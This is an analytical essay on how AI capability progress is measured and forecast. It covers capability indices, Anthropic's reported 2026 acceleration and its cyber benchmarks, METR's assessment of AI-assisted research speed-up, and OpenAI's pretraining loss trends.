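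In the comments on *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis accepts that agreement across benchmarks partly supports the idea that some models are more capable in general, though it mainly supports how the models rank. Agreement is weak evidence for the size of the gaps between them, because two measures that both rise over time will correlate even if the scale of one is badly distorted. Dropping benchmarks at random tests the average pace of progress rather than the speed-up.

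A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on a coding benchmark and lower on one that involves images. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* therefore replaces the single scale with one for each of four skills.

Forecasts are a harder test, because a trend line can turn out to be wrong. A line fitted to the ECI up to September 2024 underestimated the following year's scores. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who now works at METR, describes a similar surprise with time horizons. In early 2026 the best measured horizon was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Within about a month, the forecaster felt that their forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

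Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 293 minutes. Over those 73 days, doubling every 196 days would have raised the horizon to about 380 minutes, and doubling every 89 days to about 520. METR measured 719 minutes, which is closer to the faster trend. Without the public tasks, however, the figure would be about 430, which is closer to the slower one. The estimates are too uncertain for one pair of models to show which trend is right. A long run of successful forecasts would be good evidence for using a scale.

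Lewis compares current AI measurement to the early history of thermometers. Mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so the size of a degree depended on which liquid a thermometer used until physicists had a theory of heat. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI capability.

### Order and dates

Even without a trusted unit, the ranking of models and their release dates are enough to show that reasoning models had a real lead. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and Epoch scores it at 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7. GPT-4.5, the best model that Epoch classes as non-reasoning, came out ten weeks later and scores 137.6, with an interval from 134.9 to 139.4. The intervals don't overlap, and changing the unit can't reverse the models' order, so o1 was at least ten weeks ahead of the best non-reasoning models. Epoch's straight line for those models would put it about 16 months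 ahead, but that figure depends on the unit.

Lags between developers don't depend on the unit either. Among the models Epoch has scored, the first Chinese model to beat the original GPT-4 came out 18 months later, and the first to beat GPT-5 came out eight months later. The order of the top models can be uncertain. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.8 points more than GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026, but each score has an interval about six points wide.

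## Anthropic's 2026 models: a single jump or a steeper trend

Epoch AI's index showed no further acceleration up to August 2026, but Anthropic's internal version of it, the AECI, did. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, and published a chart that put the model well above the earlier trend. A single high point fits a one-off jump and a steeper trend equally well. Anthropic has since trained stronger models, and METR has seen the scores of some that remain unreleased, so analysts can now partly tell the two apart.

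### One model after the bend

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, which uses the same formula as the ECI but mostly Anthropic's own benchmarks. The company estimated scores for about 300 models from hundreds of benchmarks. Few models have results on both the internal and public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets is weak, and Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with ECI scores.

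To look for an acceleration, Anthropic took the best result for each of its models, kept only the models that set a new company record, and fitted two lines that meet at a breakpoint. It tried breakpoints at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got slope ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. The table gives the slopes behind the lowest and highest ratios, in AECI points per year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Slope ratio |
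|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The early slope is almost the same in both rows, so the difference comes from the later line. If the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only model after it. The later line then passes exactly through Mythos Preview's score, so there is nothing to check its slope against. The two models also came out 61 days apart, so raising Mythos Preview's score by one point would add six points a year to the slope. That score is uncertain because most of Anthropic's benchmarks were too easy for the model.

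Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, whose system card compares both models with the old trend. The trend line runs through eight earlier record-setting models, ending with Opus 4.6, and rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above the line, which at that rate is 0.43 years, or about five months, ahead of trend. Opus 4.7 is 1.0 point above the line, or about one month ahead, which is within the trend's margin of error.

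These figures help explain why the breakpoint matters so much. Suppose a model is L months ahead of trend and arrives D months after the breakpoint. If the later line starts on the old trend and ends at the new model, it covers D + L months of ordinary progress in D months, so

slope ratio = 1 + L/D.

The next table applies this formula to a single jump of 5.8 points, with the same pace of progress before and after it.

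| Months from breakpoint to model | Slope of later line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (breakpoint at Opus 4.6) | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4.4 (breakpoint at Opus 4.5) | 29 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 19 | 1.4 |
| 24 | 17 | 1.2 |

Anthropic's own ratios differ somewhat from these because its fits used slightly different data and, with the earlier breakpoint, also included Opus 4.6. But the pattern is the same. A jump of fixed size looks like a nearly fourfold acceleration if the later line starts just before it, and like a slight acceleration if the line starts two years earlier. The number of months ahead of trend does not depend on where the later line starts, so it describes a single new model better than a slope ratio does.

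By one outside calculation, Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which is two months multiplied by the ratio of 4.28. Two of those months of progress were due anyway, so the calculation puts the model about six and a half months ahead, compared with a five-month lead. The remaining difference comes from the estimates. The first system card gives an early slope of 15.7 points a year and the second gives 13.6, even though both lines end at Opus 4.6, so the scores or the choice of models must have changed between the two cards.

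A slope of 67.4 points per year also implies a climb of 11 points over 61 days, but the two models' scores on the chart are only about eight points apart. The fitted line doesn't have to pass through Opus 4.6's score. If Opus 4.6 was already somewhat above the old trend, the calculation counts that lead as progress made after its release.

The slope ratio counts only models that set a record, so Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview, did not affect it. That rule makes sense for tracking the best available model, but it excluded the only new evidence about whether Anthropic's smaller models were also improving faster. That evidence was weak anyway, because Opus 4.7 came out so soon after Mythos Preview that the stronger model had little time to help build it.

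The choice of date matters too. Anthropic had an early version of Mythos Preview in wide internal use by 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. If that version was already as capable as the final one, dating the model from then would extend its lead by that much.

To check the bend, Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models and looked at whether the slope ratio stayed stable. It also recalculated the index as it would have looked at each past release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The company says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

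### What Anthropic thought had caused it

Anthropic concluded in April that AI-assisted research had not caused the bend. In interviews, the people who made the advances behind Mythos Preview said they had done so without much help from AI. The company calls these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least support in public, because the details are confidential. It adds that any AI help must have come from earlier models, so the slope up to Mythos Preview could not show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up research.

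Anthropic staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic does not expect this to make progress four times as fast, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale. It calculated that a fourfold productivity gain would less than double the pace of progress, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times as large. Staff also reported several major discoveries by the model in its first weeks of use, but these turned out to be smaller than they first seemed, or the model had competently carried out a human's plan.

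The AECI can't show that AI caused an acceleration, because progress also speeds up when a company hires more people or buys more chips. Anthropic therefore uses the index mainly to rule out AI-driven acceleration, which can't be happening if capability isn't improving any faster.

### Hacking ability

On cybersecurity tests, Mythos Preview's lead looks somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single score with a variant of the ECI method. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of a straight line through leading models since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, and the baseline covers little more than a year.

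METR's time horizon can't provide a second estimate of the lead, because Opus 4.6 was already close to the limit of what METR can measure reliably.

Testers received an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5 at hacking, while the organisations that got access in April received a much stronger one. Epoch AI found that this difference partly explains why some people had argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. It also makes the February date a poor choice for the final model, at least for hacking.

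The other reason was that the first comparisons used benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum. Anthropic reports that on one of them, Cybench, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the 35 challenges it was given, so a better model could not have scored higher.

The highest achievable score can also be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, models try to use 898 known flaws in real software to run code of their choosing, but its designers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. Epoch AI therefore treated 65% as a perfect score, and says any ceiling of 50% or more would have given similar results.

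Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from two new benchmarks, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, on which scores were still far below the maximum. Both measure *exploit development*, the process of turning a known flaw into a working attack. Success is often all or nothing, which can make steady progress look like a jump. In earlier tests on flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic turned those flaws into a formal test, Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably.

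But all-or-nothing scoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Mythos Preview also made large gains on ExploitBench, which gives partial credit for up to 16 intermediate abilities, and on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, where Epoch AI used the average number of steps a model completes. In the Firefox tests, it also exploited a wider range of flaws than Opus 4.6. Nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws, but when Anthropic removed those, the model still found ways to use others. Across both tests it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and unreliably.

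The evidence on finding new flaws is less clear. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, the programme also included up to $100 million of credits for using the model. If the same organisations had spent that much on an older model, they might have found many of the same flaws.

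Some evidence suggests older models were already good at finding security flaws. The security company AISLE claims even small open models can recognise several of the flaws in Anthropic's showcase of Mythos Preview. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked code library, had already run other AI scanners before they got access to Mythos Preview, which then found just one minor flaw. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage may lie more in judging which flaws are serious and raising fewer false alarms, which saves human reviewers time.

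Epoch AI had no vulnerability-finding benchmark on which the best models still had room to improve, so it could not calculate months ahead of trend for finding flaws in source code. The seven-month figure mostly describes exploit development.

### Scores from unreleased models

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used data from several more months, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models. PyTorchKR's *METR의 Anthropic 내부 AI R&D 가속 평가* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that Anthropic's AECI scores rose by 15 points per year until October 2025 and by 29 points per year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

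These slopes are very close to the 15.5 and 28.8 that Anthropic obtained in April with a breakpoint at Opus 4.5. At 28.8 points a year, Anthropic's best score would have risen by about 14 points between April and October, compared with about 34 points at the other April estimate of 67.4 a year. METR's result therefore supports the lower of the two April estimates, although both analyses include some of the same models.

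Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports how much METR's estimate depends on the analysis.

| Estimate | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Values that METR would not find surprising | about 1.3 to 3 |

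A confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method. The third row gives the range when the method changes, and its lower end of 1.1 is barely an acceleration. The higher slope is also based on only a year of results, and METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, so the newest models may have the least reliable scores.

METR offers two explanations for the lower ratio with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration behind Anthropic's 1.9 might be a measurement error.

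AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's finding is narrower because it concerns benchmark scores on well-specified tasks. METR is less sure that progress has sped up as much on broader or vaguer tasks.

METR based its conclusions on more than the AECI. Over eleven weeks, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on training, computing power and staffing. However, Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not necessarily settle the matter.

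Outsiders can therefore examine the slope ratio but mostly have to trust the broader judgment. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR discussed how criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety research and improving its models. The check would have revealed little about the slope, but the cancellation shows that Anthropic controlled the scope of the work.

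### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR distinguishes between how much faster progress is than it was before and how much faster it is than it would be without AI. In METR's hypothetical example, relayed by PyTorchKR, a metric used to double every year and now grows ninefold a year, but would grow threefold if the company could not use AI. For exponential growth, METR compares the logarithms of the growth factors, so progress is log 9 / log 2 = 3.2 times as fast as before, but only log 9 / log 3 = 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. Nobody can observe how fast the metric would grow without AI, so the second ratio always involves a guess.

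METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. The AECI slope rose by 14 points a year. If AI supplied 80% of that increase, the slope without AI would be about 18 points a year, and AI would be making progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR may have divided the acceleration in some other way, but if AI contributed less than the whole speed-up, the ratio must be below 1.9.

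METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by growing its training compute faster. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also thinks factors other than AI played a larger role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. METR's 80% figure describes the pace in October 2026, after staff had used Mythos Preview and its successors for months, so AI's share of all the extra progress since October 2025 is probably lower.

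Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubled progress would require of Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the hidden evidence. At the industry pace given earlier, effective compute grows by 1.4 orders of magnitude a year, of which algorithms contribute 0.8. To double the total to 2.8 without faster growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute 2.2, which is 2.75 times as much as before. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, but widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

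Researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as time. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that

research output = √(labour × compute for experiments).

With the same compute, tripling the output takes nine times as much labour. Algorithms that improve two to three times as fast therefore require about four to nine times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so labour has to keep rising to maintain the faster pace. Cotra estimates that AI must now be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and notes that staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

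Anthropic's calculation in April, by contrast, implied that doubling the pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, ten times the fourfold gain observed. If so, a twelvefold gain is not enough, and something besides AI must explain a good part of the doubling. The disagreement is largely about how much research depends on experiments. Surveys of staff can't resolve it, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, especially when AI has changed what work they do.

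Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed the doubled-progress threshold in its safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of July 2026 had crossed an early-warning threshold. Cotra is more concerned that the speedup could compound, in which case a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year, though Anthropic removed the details of that analysis.

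A one-time doubling of the slope would not be enough for such a runaway, because an AECI that climbs by 29 points a year still follows a straight line. If acceleration compounds, the line should keep bending upwards. The public scores are too few and too uncertain to show whether it has begun to bend.

### A larger model, faster research or a late start

Mythos Preview belonged to a new model family above Anthropic's Opus models. A company that trains a larger kind of model for the first time may get a one-off gain and then continue at its old pace. If that happened here, the lead of about five months in April would have stayed about the same.

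METR's line implies that the gap above the old trend grew. After a year at 29 points instead of 15, Anthropic's scores would be 14 points above that trend, or about 11 months of progress at the old rate. The formula for slope ratios also suggests growth, because a five-month jump that lasts for the rest of a one-year window would produce a ratio of about 1.4. That is just below METR's confidence interval, although within its range across methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could still fit a single step at Mythos Preview, but that the unreleased ones rule it out. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

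That excludes a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not a jump combined with a smaller acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used an AI model to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the points quite well. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to allow time for the new model to affect research, gave a ratio of 1.69. METR's statement about training compute may not exclude a jump either. dprkay suggests it could mean only that compute did not begin to grow faster, which would still allow one unusually large model.

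Whether the models made a single jump or began a steeper trend affects forecasts. In METR's main estimate, all the extra progress since October 2025 comes from a faster pace, which may continue. If part of it came from a single increase in model size, the current pace is below 29 points a year, and Anthropic could repeat that part only by moving to an even larger kind of model.

The Opus models complicate this account. Plotted separately, they rose by 34.8 points a year in the recent period, faster than the 27 to 29 points of the Mythos line. In April, Opus 4.7 was about four and a half points behind Mythos Preview. If both slopes continued, the smaller Opus models would catch up within seven to nine months of April, so at least one slope must soon change. dprkay suspects that the Opus models are catching up because Anthropic can now train them on the larger models' outputs, a technique called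 *distillation*. This can make progress look faster for a while without a comparable advance at the frontier. But the latest Opus models are close to the Mythos line, so distillation is probably not the whole explanation.

All these fits use only a few data points with wide error bars. Two of the unreleased models differ from released models of the same date by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, which is three weeks of progress at the faster slope. dprkay also suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines. Designers create new benchmarks in response to what current models can do, and companies train their models with benchmarks in mind, so the results may look more regular than the underlying progress.

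Plotting each company separately suggests a different explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread that includes a late 2026 comment on METR's report, notes that the ECI's 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's scores show no break in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025, in both the public ECI and the AECI. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

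Two such accelerations can look like one on an industry-wide chart. Suppose OpenAI's scores rise by 7 points a year before its break and 14 after, while Anthropic's rise by 8 before its break and 16 after. Once OpenAI has sped up and taken the lead, the industry's best score rises by 14 points a year. After Anthropic speeds up and overtakes OpenAI, the best score rises by 16 points a year, which is only a seventh faster, even though Anthropic's own pace has doubled.

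This fits several results that AI assistance alone does not easily explain. Epoch AI's index showed no second acceleration by mid-August 2026. METR's slope ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers. The break began in late 2025, when Anthropic's researchers had weaker AI systems and, METR thinks, other factors mattered more. Few people credited AI assistance for the similar break at OpenAI a year earlier.

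The public index is a limited test, however, because it leaves out the unreleased models that METR's estimate partly relies on. A late start also explains why Anthropic's progress began to accelerate better than it explains what was driving it a year later. If OpenAI's experience is a guide, the new slope could persist after Anthropic has caught up, so a steady slope is not enough to tell whether reasoning training or AI assistance is now sustaining it. METR thinks it is mostly AI assistance, but its reasons are among the material that Anthropic removed.

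One cause may well have led to the other. Better reasoning training could have produced stronger models in late 2025, and those models could then have begun to speed up research. Some of the eleven researchers METR quoted gave other explanations. As dprkay notes, two mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor, and another preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic blacked out.

Data from other companies could help distinguish between the explanations. If AI assistance is now driving progress at Anthropic, other developers that rely on it heavily should be speeding up again too. If Anthropic was only catching up, there is no particular reason to expect a company that made its gains from reasoning models in 2024 to accelerate in 2026.

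## The 2026 acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss

Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 show a second acceleration, following its 2024 gains from reasoning models, but in pretraining loss instead of benchmark scores. Pachocki, who released the figures as part of a proposal for industry-wide limits, argues that developers' various training methods mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from learning to predict a very large body of text. On that view, how fast the predictions improve is central to understanding progress in AI.

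### Thirteen base models and an unnamed one

To calculate loss, a developer runs a model over a text and records the probability it gives each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 50% and 25%, their losses are 0.69 and 1.39, and the average is 1.04.

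OpenAI used a fixed sample of its internal code, which it kept out of training. Staff quoted in *GPT 4.5* call this codebase their best test text because they know it has never been public. The values below come from a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *AI開発に共通の上限を、OpenAI主任科学者が提案* (2026). Models in the same row share a value.

| Date | Model | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 0.986 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 0.913 |
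| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.909 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o, o1 | 0.904 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 0.876 |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1, o3 | 0.902 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1 | 0.893 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 0.888 |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 | 0.871 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.848 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.828 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 0.783 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 |
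| November 2026 | Unnamed internal model | 0.732 |

These numbers are easier to interpret as probabilities. The geometric mean of the probabilities that GPT-3.5 gave to the correct next token was 37%. It was 40% for GPT-4, 41% for GPT-5.2 almost three years later, and 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra after another eleven months.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham at METR fitted two joined lines to the 13 public values, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November. The same improvement would have taken 0.117 / 0.022 = 5.3 years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about 4.6 years ahead of the old trend. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 had a smaller lead over the old line, of almost three years.

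METR says the recent fall in loss is four to ten times as fast as the earlier one, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If the breakpoint stays in February, those ratios put OpenAI between 2.3 and 6.8 years ahead of the earlier trend.

Much of this range comes from the choice of starting model for the baseline, as lines drawn between individual models show. Loss fell by 0.147 a year between February and November 2026. Before that, it had fallen by 0.029 a year since GPT-3.5 but by only 0.014 a year since GPT-4, because almost two-thirds of the improvement since GPT-3.5 came in the year between those two models. The recent pace is therefore five times the old one if the baseline starts at GPT-3.5 and ten times if it starts at GPT-4.

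### The same models on a capability index

Benchmark scores rose considerably during the years when pretraining loss changed little. The next table lists each base model's loss alongside Epoch AI's score for a finished model built on it, assuming that the "Pro" versions use the same base models as the standard ones.

| Model | Loss of base model | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 126 |
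| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 143 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 138 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-5 | 0.893 | 150 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.888 | 155 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.871 | 159 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0.848 | 162 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 Pro, loss fell by 0.025 and the index rose by 29 points. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro, loss fell by 0.040, but the index rose by only 7 points. The two metrics also rank some models differently. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3's base model, but o3 scores 11 points higher on the index.

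In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal losses but scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, so the chart can't show those gains. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores but hardly changed loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models.

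This explains why the index rose while loss stayed flat, but not why the index did not speed up once loss began to fall. The accelerations Epoch AI found occurred in 2024, and neither the ECI nor METR's capability index, the MCI, has a break in early 2026.

METR suggests an answer in a research note of 5 December, which Techkoll summarises. Loss measures how well a model predicts one token at a time, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and models differ in how effectively they use them. A model that gets better at this can score higher on benchmarks even when its loss hardly changes. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly through better use of long outputs in 2024 and 2025, and mainly through better prediction in 2026. Total capability could then have risen steadily even though the main source of the gains changed. METR presents this as a hypothesis, and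 it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much models improve without any reduction in loss. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, Ivanov predicted each model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss, adjusted for tokenizer differences. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half their progress came from something other than lower loss.

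If OpenAI's models behave similarly, a sevenfold faster fall in loss should bend the index upwards unless the other half of progress, the gains from long outputs, happened to slow enough at the same time to offset it. METR's explanation requires such a slowdown, which is possible, but nobody has measured it directly. Ivanov also doubts how far the result applies to closed models, whose developers may divide their effort differently.

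The index could also fail to reflect an improvement that shows up in the loss. OpenAI tests its models on unsolved mathematical problems, and according to 日本時事新聞, Pachocki reports that major results began to arrive one after another once the company switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. GPT-6 Astra's loss was only about 0.02 higher. A model either solves an open problem or doesn't, so steady improvement in its reasoning could produce this kind of sudden success. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

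### What a step in loss costs

A model needs more than twice as much extra compute for some small improvements in loss as for others of the same size. Researchers usually describe the relation with a *scaling law*,

L = L_min + a / C^α,

where L is loss, C is effective compute, and a and α are positive constants. L_min is the floor, the loss that remains even with unlimited compute because some of the text is inherently unpredictable. A programmer's choice between two equally good variable names is an example. Solving for compute gives the multiple needed to move from loss L₁ to a lower loss L₂:

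C₂ / C₁ = ((L₁ − L_min) / (L₂ − L_min))^(1/α).

As loss approaches the floor, a drop of the same size removes a larger share of the loss that remains above it, so it requires a larger multiple of compute. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) notes that OpenAI does not know the floor for its test code. The table therefore shows results for two possible floors, with α set to 0.15 for illustration.

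| Fall in loss | Compute multiple if the floor is 0.5 | Compute multiple if the floor is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 3.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 4.4 | 15 |

Converting loss into effective compute with the scaling law makes OpenAI's acceleration look more abrupt. The recent reductions in loss came closer to the loss floor, where a given reduction corresponds to a larger increase in effective compute. The speed-up is visible here because effective compute is plotted against calendar time, and a chart with effective compute on the horizontal axis would hide it. The next table converts the fall in loss from GPT-3.5 to February 2026, and from then to GPT-6.2 Astra, into orders of magnitude of effective compute per year.

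| Assumed floor | Before February 2026 | After February 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.4 | 6.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 2.0 | 7.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.38 | 4.0 | 10.5 |

Between the same models, loss fell five times as fast after February as before. The ratio of the two rates is always higher when measured in effective compute, and it doubles if the loss floor is 0.7. The floor can't be much higher than 0.7, because the internal model reached a loss of 0.732. A different α would change the yearly figures but not the ratios, because α cancels out.

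OpenAI's models give a reason not to trust any particular version of this curve. According to staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, the company used each whole version number to mark roughly a hundredfold increase. If that refers to effective compute, half a version number is a tenfold step. Loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and by 0.037, about half as much, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Under the scaling law, each further tenfold step would lower loss by about half as much as the step before it. All future steps together would then lower loss by only another 0.038, to a floor of 0.838.

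In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's loss fell below the floor of the curve fitted to the three earlier models. Loss can't fall below a real floor, so either the steps between models were not tenfold increases in effective compute, or something else changed, such as the mix of training data. A forecaster who had fitted the same curve in early 2025 would have concluded that pretraining had little room left to improve.

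### Why loss began to fall faster

A delay followed by a catch-up best explains the shape of the curve. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw says it is widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Once it solved those problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then use computing power it had not yet put into larger runs.

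The timing is plausible because gw allows five to six months between Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra, and outside estimates put a very large training run at three to four months. The account relies on a public remark and industry hearsay. gw does not claim it is definitely true, only that any alternative should have to be more convincing.

GPT-4.5 gives this account some support. Its loss of 0.876 in February 2025 was OpenAI's lowest for a year, below those of GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 falls by 0.038 a year. GPT-5.6 Sol was still slightly behind that line in July 2026, after five months of unusually rapid improvement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.3 years ahead of the line, compared with 4.6 years ahead of METR's baseline.

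The line is based on two models, one of them unusually large, so it isn't a better baseline than METR's. But it suggests that much of the measured lead comes from counting a stall as the normal pace. A backlog of research should also run out, and loss would then fall more slowly, but that slowdown hasn't happened yet. The four releases after February lowered loss by 0.023, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.022, and the internal model's loss is another 0.029 lower.

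An increase in training compute alone could produce the same curve, and readers can't tell from OpenAI's chart whether it did, because the horizontal axis is the date. Raschka would like to see the same loss plotted against the number of training operations. Extra compute would explain the break if the 2026 models lay on the old curve, but if they lay well below it, OpenAI must have found better algorithms or better data. In a footnote relayed by 日本時事新聞, Pachocki credits most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

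The same footnote attributes only part of the acceleration to automation, though Pachocki says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. According to an OpenAI report of 18 November, every idea that the pretraining staff considered important for GPT-6 Astra came from a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, staff said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding system, and some said it had supplied an important insight.

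Loss fell by 0.110 between the February models and GPT-6.2 Astra, and 0.088 of that drop had occurred by the time GPT-6 Astra came out. Ideas from AI therefore can't explain the first 80% of the fall. AI could still have sped up that work by writing code and running experiments, which a question about ideas wouldn't measure. AI's contribution also seems to be growing, so it may matter more for future reductions in loss than for this one.

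Some of the bend could come from how loss is measured. OpenAI changed its *tokenizer*, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for the change. The new tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it usually splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens. A longer token is harder to predict, so loss per token can rise even when a model predicts the text equally well.

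If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5% fewer tokens and OpenAI made no correction, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 would be 0.961 in the new units. Loss would then have fallen by 0.031 a year from GPT-4 to February 2026 instead of 0.014, and the later pace would be less than five times the earlier one instead of ten times. An uncorrected change could have made the flat years look flatter than they were, but it would not explain the fall in 2026, which came well after the switch.

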